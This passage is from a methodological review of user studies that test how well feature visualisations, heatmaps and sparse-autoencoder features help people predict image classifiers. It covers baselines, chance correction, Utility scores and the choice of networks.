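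Photographs might also seem to have an unfair advantage as reference images, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but less convincing if the aim is to find out what the unit responds to, because a participant can succeed by matching the general look of the images. If the strong reference images all show dogs and the weak ones all show food, anyone would pick the query image with the dog, whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or collars. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how the participants did it.

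### Covering part of the photograph

In the follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this shortcut by making both query images from the same photograph, one that strongly activated the unit. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

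This task applies counterfactual simulation to a single feature. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that someone who knows what makes a unit respond should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Participants can no longer succeed by matching the general look of the images, because both copies show the same animal in the same place. Someone who mistakes a dog unit for a grass unit could score highly in the first task, but would answer incorrectly in this one whenever one square covers the dog and the other covers the grass.

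The task should also favour synthetic images if their supporters are right. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. An optimisation program that builds an image from scratch need not add the face if the unit responds only to the eyes.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units with 250 online participants, 50 in each of five conditions. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with no reference images. Accuracy was about as high, at 66% to 67%, with ordinary photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important region. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers also took the test and did only one to six points better than the online participants.

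Much of the 68% score may not reflect an understanding of the unit. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63%, as would one who always chose the copy whose square covered the plainer region. Neither rule requires reference images.

In the first task, where the query images were two different photographs, online participants scored 19 points higher with photographs than with synthetic images. The gap vanished when the query images were two copies of one photograph. The two experiments shared only some of their units, but much of the photographs' advantage probably came from general resemblance.

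One limit of the test is that each square was 40% as wide as the image, large enough to cover a dog's eyes and most of its face together. The test can therefore distinguish a dog from the grass it stands on but will often fail to distinguish eyes from faces, which is the kind of distinction synthetic images are meant to clarify. Scores also varied widely between units, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, so some errors may reflect pairs that had nearly equal effects.

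### Moving the square

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the same task in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to test MACO, a new method for making synthetic images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. In newer and deeper networks, the older method from Olah and colleagues makes the fine patterns too strong, so the result looks like noise. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases.

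Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares by Zimmermann and colleagues' rule. Participants who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because the second square often landed on empty background. The figure was 60% in the earlier study, probably because Zimmermann and colleagues tested units in the middle of the network, whereas Fel and colleagues tested output units, each of which gives the score for one label, such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile". If a unit responds to the main object in a photograph, people can guess which copy activates it more by looking for the one that still shows the object.

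For the main study, Fel and colleagues therefore moved the second square onto a different object in the photograph or a different part of the same object. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who had done significantly worse than guessing, leaving 174 for analysis. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 labels in three networks. One group saw the older visualisations, two groups saw versions of MACO, and a control group saw none.

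MACO raised the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) to about 2.0 times those of the control group with one version and 2.5 times with the other. If the control group had been right 60% of the time, doubling the odds would have raised that to 75%. The older visualisations did not differ significantly from showing nothing.

This experiment comes closer to the classifier's decision than the two before it because the units were label scores. Using label scores also allows another shortcut, since a participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can use general knowledge to pick the copy in which the broccoli is visible. The result is good evidence that MACO makes the label easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that people learned which parts of the broccoli the network relies on, because only the trials with both squares on the same object required that.

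### From single units to combinations

All three studies assume that it makes sense to interpret units individually. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as dog ears and leather shoes. A common theory, called superposition, is that a network needs to represent more patterns than it has units, so it represents each pattern with a combination of units, and these combinations overlap. If this is right, a person who can't find a single pattern in what a unit responds to may have understood the unit correctly, because there was no such pattern to find.

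A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the separate patterns. It takes the first network's activity for an image, or a patch of one, and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It must then rebuild the original activity from that list:

$$e \approx b + \sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Here $e$ is the original activity, $b$ is a constant and each $d_k$ is a learned combination of units. The feature's activation, $z_k$, measures how strongly that combination is present. Training adjusts the combinations until the rebuilt activity is close to the original while only a few $z_k$ are active at once. In one version tested in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the autoencoder turned 384 numbers for each image patch into 12,288, of which about 100 were active. Because so few can be active at once, the autoencoder tends to learn combinations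 that recur across many images.

Training does not require the combinations to make sense to people, so researchers still have to check. The quickest way is to ask for ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if each was interpretable. As with ratings of trust, there is no correct answer to compare these ratings with.

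### A study of two features

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) reports a more demanding test. It used the features for branches and water that an autoencoder had learned from DINO's activity on CUB photographs. For each feature, participants first saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each square for how active the feature was there. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the score for every square of ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random.

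This task requires much more than a choice between two images, and participants took 25 minutes on average for just two features. Naming a feature was evidently easier than predicting how strongly it would respond. Most participants named branches and water correctly, but the correlation between their predicted scores and the real ones averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect, and it varied a great deal from person to person.

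The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could replace the participants. They gave Google's language model Gemma written captions of the squares instead of the photographs, and it scored 0.66 and 0.88. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) similarly uses an AI model for the two-image forced choice, giving it a description of a feature and having it answer A or B. Such a replacement is useful only if the model does worse on the same cases as people do. Across 14 photographs, the correlation between Gemma's scores and the human ones was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 14 photographs as independent although they all came from the same two features.

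The sample was also small. Of the 21 people who started, the researchers kept 16 and removed those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Excluding them makes sense for a comparison with Gemma, but some may have found the features hard to understand, so the human averages may be too high.

Testing only two features limits the September 2026 study more than its number of participants does. Borowski and colleagues had only ten people in their first experiment, but each judged 45 units in every condition, and the main result held up with 260 others. A thousand more participants in the 2026 study would have given precise figures for branches and water but no evidence about the other 12,286 features. The researchers also picked these two from among the most strongly activating features, and both are things that people have everyday words for. The 2026 study does establish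 that some features of this kind are clear enough for most people to name.

In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that testing more features stabilised a network's average score more than collecting more answers about each feature did. The main study analysed responses from 377 participants and covered between 500 and 1,300 autoencoder features in each of six networks. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. This addresses one of the conditions for drawing conclusions about decisions from tests of features, but participants did not have to predict the label itself.

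In one of their two tasks, people saw a MACO visualisation and nine strongly activating photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in the photographs. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. There was no second image, so they couldn't answer by elimination. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network. The researchers used another heatmap to determine the correct place, so a good click could be scored as wrong if that heatmap was faulty. When they rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, the networks stayed in broadly the same order.

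## Baselines and prior knowledge

People can often predict an image classifier's decision just by recognising what is in the picture. Researchers therefore need to know what score participants would reach without understanding the classifier, and that score is often higher than random guessing would give.

### Agreement without understanding

Suppose the hound team's classifier is right on 90% of photographs, and a dog breeder who knows nothing about it is right on 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the breeder is no more likely to slip on a photograph that the classifier gets wrong. When the team asks for a prediction of the classifier's decision, the breeder names the true breed. With only two breeds, the answers match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

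$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The breeder predicts 86% of the decisions without knowing anything about the model. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the same formula to work out how often a person and a network would be right or wrong on the same images by accident. They correct for it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on agreement between human raters:

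$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. If someone who knew dogs as well as the breeder predicted 90% of the decisions, kappa would be 0.04 / 0.14, or 0.29, which means that person would have closed 29% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

If the team instead picks equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, the breeder's agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. The breeder's skill no longer affects agreement, because someone who is right on a share $p$ of the photographs gets $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $p$.

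That result depends on the errors being independent. Both the person and the classifier may misidentify a blurred or half-hidden dog. If people name the breed correctly on 98% of the photographs the classifier got right but only 80% of those it got wrong, they will match 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 59% of its decisions on a set balanced between the two, again without understanding the classifier.

How often people and classifiers share errors depends on the images. Geirhos and colleagues found that kappa between people and standard networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues found that people tended to struggle with the same categories of ordinary ImageNet photographs as ResNet-50 did.

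In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case, in which language models instead of people predicted the decisions of text classifiers. They used equal numbers of right and wrong decisions and gave the language models only a task description and the class names. On several datasets, the language models still matched more than 70% of the classifier's decisions. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40% of its errors, even if they matched every right decision.

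Balancing the images lowers the score people can get from prior knowledge, but researchers still have to measure what people score without the explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin and colleagues, therefore goes too far in treating any score above 50% on balanced images as a sign of some understanding of the model.

### What the remedies cost in realism

A balanced study shows people equal numbers of correct and wrong decisions, although the classifier may be wrong on only one photograph in ten in normal use. Yang and colleagues showed participants ImageNet photographs and asked them to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had chosen for each. ResNet-50 was wrong on two thirds of these photographs.

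The 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two labels predicted 85.3% of the classifier's correct decisions but only 32.5% of its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, meaning that people assume the classifier will give the answer they would give. When people knew the categories well, they predicted the classifier's correct decisions more accurately and its errors less accurately.

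Another 66 people also saw example photographs and heatmaps. They predicted 78.9% of the right decisions and 44.0% of the wrong ones. The explanations made them more likely to expect an error, which improved their predictions of wrong decisions but worsened their predictions of right ones. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on the mix of right and wrong decisions. The first row below gives the published totals. The other two rows are new calculations from the published figures, and they assume that people would answer the same way whatever the mix.

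| Share of the classifier's decisions that are right | Predicted correctly without explanations | Predicted correctly with explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% | +5.2 |
| One half | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| Nine tenths | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 |

The change becomes negative once the classifier is right more than about 64% of the time. So a balanced study could report that an explanation helps people predict a classifier, even though the same explanation would make their predictions worse in ordinary use.

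Researchers can keep the balanced images and avoid this problem by reporting scores for right and wrong decisions separately. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) went further by sorting natural images into six groups based on the classifier's confidence and correctness, testing equal numbers from each, and weighting the scores by how common each group was in the full dataset.

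Separate scores can also reveal effects that a total hides. *I-CEE* (2023) compared a method that tailors explanations to the user's expertise with the Bayesian Teaching method. On CUB, both groups predicted the classifier's decisions about equally well overall, but people with tailored explanations did better on the photographs that the classifier got wrong. This is weak evidence, because the classifier got only six of the 15 test photographs wrong.

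Another remedy is to hide the label names, as Kim and colleagues did in HIVE. Yang and colleagues replaced names such as "barn" and "flagpole" with "Category A" and "Category B" in some conditions. People predicted slightly better with the real names, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Participants without names still saw example photographs of each category, so they could tell that Category A consisted of barns.

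Hiding the class names is also unrealistic, since people who use a classifier normally see its labels. It lets an explanation score well just by revealing what the anonymous labels stand for. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an "explanation" that only named the predicted class. When the real names were hidden, it scored higher than all the genuine concept explanations they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

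Researchers can choose categories that participants don't know. Colin and colleagues used leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which people cannot tell apart by shape. Lay participants would be unlikely to know the difference in advance, but they could learn it during the study. Without explanations, they predicted 70.1% of the classifier's decisions after five reference images and 78.6% after 15. If a classifier is accurate, learning to tell the plants apart is nearly the same as learning to predict the classifier, so participants who predict better with a heatmap may have learned about the plants rather than the classifier. The study also excludes the prior knowledge that botanists, the most likely users of a leaf classifier, would have.

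Prior knowledge sometimes has only a small effect. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the category, then had them judge whether the classifier's label was right. On ImageNet, people who saw no explanation were right 73.1% of the time with categories they said they knew and 69.9% with the others. On Stanford Dogs, the two figures were almost identical. But everyone first saw a definition and three sample photographs of the predicted category, which would have narrowed the gap. The comparison also relies on people's own reports of what they knew.

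For familiar categories, balancing requires enough errors to choose from, and an accurate classifier makes few errors on most pairs of labels. Colin and colleagues therefore searched ImageNet for a pair that ResNet-50 often got wrong and settled on kit fox and red fox. This let them balance the images without changing the network. However, categories that a classifier confuses are likely to look alike, and a heatmap that covers the ears of both foxes may not show which property of the ears matters. A poor result on such a pair is weak evidence of how well heatmaps would work on easier ones.

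All four remedies change the images or the labels. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes an experiment that measured prior knowledge directly. Its 149 participants predicted a classifier's output for 60 images and also gave their own label for each. Researchers can then analyze only the images on which a person disagrees with the classifier, where someone who projects their own answer will always be wrong. This works with any mix of images, although asking people for their own answer may remind them that the classifier's could differ.

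### Four baselines

Once researchers have chosen the images, they need something to compare the score with. The hound team could compare its Grad-CAM group with any of these:

| Baseline | What it would be in the hound study | What a higher score with Grad-CAM would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal chance | 50%, because there are two options | People did better than blind guessing, perhaps only because they know dogs |
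| No explanation | The score of people who see the reference images and decisions | Adding the heatmaps helped in some way |
| Confidence score only | The score of people who also see the classifier's confidence | The heatmaps helped more than a number that the classifier already provides |
| Heatmap that ignores the model | The score of people who see heatmaps made without the classifier | The heatmaps helped because of what they show about the classifier |

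Studies differ in what they give the group without explanations. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed all 64 participants the same 12 example photographs, with the classifier's decisions, for each of 14 test photographs. Participants predicted whether the classifier would detect a cat or a horse in the test photograph. Half of them saw heatmaps on the examples and were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other half. Since both halves saw the same examples, the heatmaps probably caused the difference, although it was only just significant (p = 0.045).

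Yang and colleagues gave their comparison group no examples, so their gain of 5.2 points combines the effects of the examples and the heatmaps. For each test photograph, they also chose the examples most likely to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's decision. Both the choice of examples and the heatmap on the test photograph could hint at the answer, so the gain may be partly label leakage.

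Confidence scores are a useful baseline because they take no extra work to produce. If people can spot doubtful decisions from a confidence of 0.40, a heatmap has to help them more than the score already does. Alqaraawi and colleagues varied scores and heatmaps independently: a quarter of the participants saw both, a quarter saw neither, and the rest saw one or the other. The scores, which were given for the examples but not for the test photograph, made no significant difference to participants' predictions.

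None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that any heatmap would improve people's performance. A colourful overlay might make them look at the photographs more carefully or keep them interested. Colin and colleagues tested this by giving one group bottom-up saliency maps, which mark whatever stands out visually and don't use the classifier. If heatmaps helped by holding people's attention, these maps should have helped too.

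The bottom-up maps did not help participants. Relative to people without heatmaps, the group that saw them scored 0.95 on huskies and wolves, 1.02 on leaves and 0.94 on foxes, where 1 means no difference. Grad-CAM's advantage with huskies and wolves therefore came from what its heatmaps showed, not from the mere presence of an overlay. The evidence is weak for Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The drops were only three or four percentage points, and with about 30 people per group and seven questions per round, differences of that size can easily occur by chance.

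Nguyen and colleagues used a more demanding version of this control. Their model-blind heatmaps came from PoolNet, a separate network that highlights the main object in a photograph. Participants saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence and judged whether the label was right. Across natural ImageNet photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, participants' accuracy averaged 72.4% with no heatmap, 72.1% with PoolNet's and 72.6% with Grad-CAM's.

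Grad-CAM thus did no better than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. PoolNet's heatmaps can still help a person check a label, because they show where the main object is. People's performance with these heatmaps shows how well they can do with that information alone, so PoolNet is a better baseline than the bottom-up maps for testing a heatmap that mostly outlines objects.

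### The same people or different people

Researchers can compare each person's score before and after seeing explanations, or compare separate groups. Hase and Bansal chose the before-and-after design. Its main advantage is that each person serves as their own baseline, so a participant who is good at the task does not distort the comparison.

The weakness is that other things change between the two tests. One is practice, which Colin and colleagues raise as an objection to Hase and Bansal's design. Reversing the order of the tests would not solve this, because people cannot forget an explanation before taking the other test. Regression to the mean is another risk, because a group that scores low by bad luck will tend to do better next time without any help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started above the average or within 1.15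 points of it.

Colin and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition. This removes practice effects from the comparison and lets other researchers test a new method against the existing results, but it requires more participants to detect small effects. In Nguyen and colleagues' group without heatmaps, individual scores on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 8.3 points. With that much variation and 30 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is about four points. A study would need roughly 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

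Most of that variation probably arose because the test was short. Each person answered 30 scored questions, and at an accuracy of 72%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about eight points among people of equal ability. On Stanford Dogs, the standard deviation was 11.4 points, of which luck would account for about nine, which suggests that people differed in their ability to judge dog breeds. A before-and-after design would be more useful for Stanford Dogs, while longer tests would help more with ImageNet.

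*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) combines the two designs. Participants first saw a reference image with its classification, then saw it again with an explanation. Each of three groups received a different type of explanation. Practice should affect the groups about equally, so it should not bias the comparison between types. It could still inflate the measured gain from each type, because the explanation always came second.

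### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues call their ratio of the two groups' accuracies Utility-K:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the classifier's decision on a new image, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ reference images with explanations. The zero in $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ means that the baseline group sees no explanations, though it studies the same images and decisions.

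In the husky and wolf experiment, people who had studied five images with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's decisions, compared with 55.7% for people who had studied them without heatmaps. Utility-5 is therefore 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The same calculation gives 1.29 after 10 images and 1.34 after 15. The average of the three is 1.34, the overall Utility that Colin and colleagues report.

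A ratio is easy to read, but its maximum depends on the baseline. A perfect score would give 1.80 with a baseline of 55.7%, but only 1.43 with the 70.1% that people reached after five leaf images. The best heatmap method for leaves raised that 70.1% to 83.2%, a Utility-5 of 1.19, which looks far less impressive than Grad-CAM's 1.39 with huskies and wolves.

The gap nearly disappears if the gain is instead divided by the difference between the baseline and a perfect score, as in Cohen's kappa. Grad-CAM's gain was 49% of that difference for huskies and wolves, and the best method's gain for leaves was 44%. Colin and colleagues do not report these percentages, but they can be calculated from the published scores.

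### Guessing rates that depend on the network

The same choice arises in the two-image test of single features, where some participants work by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination raises the guessing rate for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

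One experiment kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 out of 50,000. The replacements should reveal almost nothing about what the feature responds to, so people without another strategy should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants averaged 60.0% over 2,480 trials with ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and 46 participants averaged 53.6% over 1,840 trials with ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

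Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had earlier found that people scored 83% with ResNet-50 and 80% with ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand. Colin and colleagues argue that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own guessing rate. ResNet-50 is 23 percentage points above its guessing rate and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above, though they report these differences as percentages. The ratios and shares below are new calculations from the same scores.

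| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Measured guessing rate | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Ratio | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Share of the room above the guessing rate | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-B/32 is ahead on the difference and the ratio, but the two networks are almost level on the share. To see why, suppose that people understand a feature well enough to be certain of the answer in a share $u$ of trials, and otherwise guess with success rate $b$. Their score is then $s = u + (1-u)b$, which rearranges to

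$$u = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement over the guessing rate that participants achieved. Under the same assumptions, the difference $s - b$ equals $(1-b)u$, so it is smaller for a network with a higher guessing rate, even when people understand its features equally well. The ratio has the same bias. The share is the better correction if people either know the answer or guess, though real participants often have partial knowledge.

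It is also debatable how much of the 60.0% should count as guessing. Someone who works out that a feature does not respond to corn has learned at least a little about the feature. People may also rely less on elimination when they have informative examples of what activates the feature, in which case the control experiment overstates how much elimination contributed to the original scores.

For both networks, the share ranges from about 55% to 59% across the confidence intervals for the guessing rates, before accounting for uncertainty in the original scores. The control experiment is strong evidence that raw scores from different networks are not directly comparable, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand than ResNet-50.

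## Choosing the models

Colin and colleagues were able to compare ResNet-50 with ViT-B/32 because an earlier study had tested people on both. Many experiments use only one network, but their conclusions are often worded as if they applied to image classifiers in general.

In practice, a model is one particular set of weights. Those weights depend on the architecture (how the network arranges its arithmetic steps), the training images, the training goal, and the random numbers that set the starting weights. Changing any of these produces a different classifier, which may make the same decisions for different reasons.

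### Why the same few networks recur

Researchers often choose a network because earlier papers used it. Nguyen and colleagues picked ResNet-34 because "ResNets were widely used in feature attribution research". It was also convenient because a public version trained on ImageNet already existed, and ImageNet's labels include the Stanford Dogs breeds, so one network could serve both their experiments.

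Using the same models as earlier studies makes results easier to compare. If Grad-CAM fails to help people understand a ResNet's decisions, its supporters can't blame an unusual network. But ten teams could test ten explanation methods and learn only how those methods perform on ResNets.

Other researchers choose the network on which an explanation method was developed. Chris Olah and colleagues developed their synthetic feature visualisations largely on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and Borowski and colleagues tested people on the same network. This choice favoured the synthetic images, so the finding that ordinary photographs worked better is stronger evidence against them. A success for the synthetic images would have been weaker evidence, because the method might work only on InceptionV1.

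Sometimes the choice of explanation determines which model a study can use. ProtoPNet's patches are part of how it reaches a decision, so a study can't show the same kind of explanation for a ResNet-50. If participants find ProtoPNet easier to follow than a ResNet-50 with heatmaps, the difference could come from the model, the explanation, or both.

Finally, researchers can choose several networks that differ in one property, such as size. Only this approach can show whether the property matters, but each network needs its own explanations and usually its own participants.

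### What one network can show

Suppose an explanation improves people's predictions by $\mu$ points on average across all the classifiers that someone cares about. For classifier $i$, the gain is

$$g_i = \mu + m_i$$

where $m_i$ is how far that classifier departs from the average. A study of one classifier estimates $g_i$. Adding participants and images makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't reduce $m_i$ or show how large such departures tend to be. If the hound team found a six-point gain with 20,000 participants instead of 200, it would know the gain for its own ResNet-50 very accurately and would know no more about the next network.

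Testing one network is enough to refute a universal claim. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on ResNet-34, Grad-CAM helped people no more than an object outline did, so Grad-CAM does not always beat an outline. It might still help more than an outline on a network that often relies on backgrounds. Testing one network can also show that an effect is possible, as when heatmaps helped people predict the husky and wolf classifier's decisions.

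*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) uses a thought experiment to show how much a heatmap can depend on the network. Every image in a collection consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right, and both are equally accurate. A faithful heatmap for one would be completely wrong for the other. Ordinary photographs rarely allow such a clean split, as the paper acknowledges, but two accurate classifiers could still weigh a basset hound's long ears, short legs and colouring differently.

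### Retraining a network or changing its architecture

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, April 2026) measured how far real networks differ in this way. Its models predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images, rather than choosing labels. The study used 1,367 images that 25 people had rated. The researchers froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained a small add-on to turn each network's features into a rating. They trained each add-on ten times, with new random starting weights and a new split of the images each time.

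Retraining changed the Grad-CAM heatmaps little for four of the networks, whose ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation was lower for EfficientNetB3 (0.85) and DenseNet161 (0.78). The hottest areas were less stable. To compare the top 5% of pixels in two versions, overlap was measured as the pixels they shared divided by all the pixels that either one marked. The average overlap was at least 0.77 for the four stable networks but only 0.46 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.41 for DenseNet161. A participant who looks mainly at the brightest spot could therefore learn something different from two versions of DenseNet161, although the versions made very similar predictions.

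This was a mild test of retraining because the layer that Grad-CAM relies on was frozen, so all ten versions had the same features and could differ only in how they used them.

There is less evidence from full retraining. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared two separately trained InceptionV3 networks and found that their heatmaps differed considerably with every method it tried. *CASE* (2025) ranked heatmap methods by how much their heatmaps changed from one label to another, and the ranking stayed the same when it retrained DenseNet-201 five times on a collection of small images. The two findings are compatible, because individual heatmaps can change while one method remains better than another. If the same is true of user studies, a comparison between two methods should be more likely to hold after retraining than a finding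 about which cues people learned.

Re Depaolini and Hasson found that changing the architecture made a much larger difference. Grad-CAM heatmaps from different networks agreed moderately at best. A second method covers small patches of the image and records how the prediction changes. With this method, the average correlation was near zero for every pair of networks except the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, where it was 0.35. Agreement was also low with LIME, which covers irregular regions of the image.

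Low agreement could mean that the networks used different cues or that the heatmaps were mostly noise. For LIME, random noise cannot fully explain the low agreement, because its heatmaps for retrained versions of the same network had correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. The researchers could not run this check on the patch-covering method because it took hours per image.

Some of the networks did use different information. People tended to rate sharp, well-made images as more authentic, so a model could predict authenticity ratings by measuring image quality, as the two VGG networks did. After the researchers statistically removed the effect of quality, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. Yet VGG-19 had matched the original ratings slightly better than EfficientNetB3 had, so someone choosing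 between those two on accuracy alone would not have known that they worked differently.

No participants used these heatmaps to make predictions, so the study does not show how much people's scores would vary between networks, but its findings make it risky to assume that the scores would stay the same.

### Nine networks and no gain from scale

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest comparison involving people. It tests whether larger networks and larger training sets make single units easier to understand. Larger training sets might help because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on more human-like features. Larger networks might help because they have more units, so fewer of them may have to respond to several unrelated things.

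They tested nine networks, chosen to vary four properties:

| Property | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Design | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50 and the deeper DenseNet-201; also ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which use different building blocks |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million ImageNet images, against CLIP versions trained on 400 million images |
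| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the image |

The robustness comparison comes closest to isolating one property, but some of the others vary more than one. The CLIP networks differ from their counterparts in the amount of data and in learning from captions instead of labels. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in design as well as size.

The researchers drew 84 units from each network. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. A network's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than over its units, and it gives no extra weight to the units that matter most for decisions.

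Participants did the two-image forced choice with either photographs or synthetic images as references. Sixty-three people completed 40 trials each for every combination of network and reference type, which gave 30 answers per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses in total, including some from a version with harder images, and kept the 76,000 that passed their checks for attention and repeat participation. They discarded 43% of the data, which is a lot, but they applied the same rules to every network, so the exclusions probably did not favour any one of them.

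With photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. People scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, and the more accurate networks were no easier to understand.

The study could have missed small differences. The researchers planned it to detect gaps of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter. In their pilot, scores for individual units had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, that implies a margin of error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two networks. The three-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 could easily be chance, even before any correction for guessing rates. A large benefit from scale is very unlikely, but scale could still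 raise or lower scores by two or three points.

An average over layers can also hide changes within a network. In both CLIP networks, people understood units in later layers much better than units in earlier ones, but this trend was far weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Training on larger datasets may have made late layers easier to understand and early layers harder, leaving the average unchanged. The late layers matter more to someone interested in decisions.

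### Visualisation settings made for GoogLeNet

Unlike photographs, the synthetic images came from an optimisation program whose settings researchers had mostly tuned to make good pictures for GoogLeNet. If the same settings produce poor pictures for ConvNeXt-B, people will score badly on ConvNeXt-B even if its units respond to simple things.

The two settings that mattered most were the number of steps for which the program adjusts the pixels and the diversity weight, which pushes the images in a set to differ from one another. The weight is there so that a unit that responds to both dog ears and shoes gets pictures of both. If it is too high, the images no longer activate the unit strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best values depended on the network and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer.

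They therefore chose the settings separately for each unit:

1. Record the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Generate synthetic images with no diversity weight, and check that they activate the unit more strongly than that.
3. Increase the diversity weight tenfold at a time until the images fall below the photograph's level.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, and keep the largest weight that still works.

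In each run, the program also stopped by itself once further steps brought little improvement, after a minimum of 2,500 steps.

This procedure makes the images comparable in how strongly they activate their units, but some may still be easier for people to read than others. Zimmermann and colleagues also kept other design choices that earlier researchers had made for GoogLeNet. They found no method they trusted for vision transformers, so they tested those networks only with photographs.

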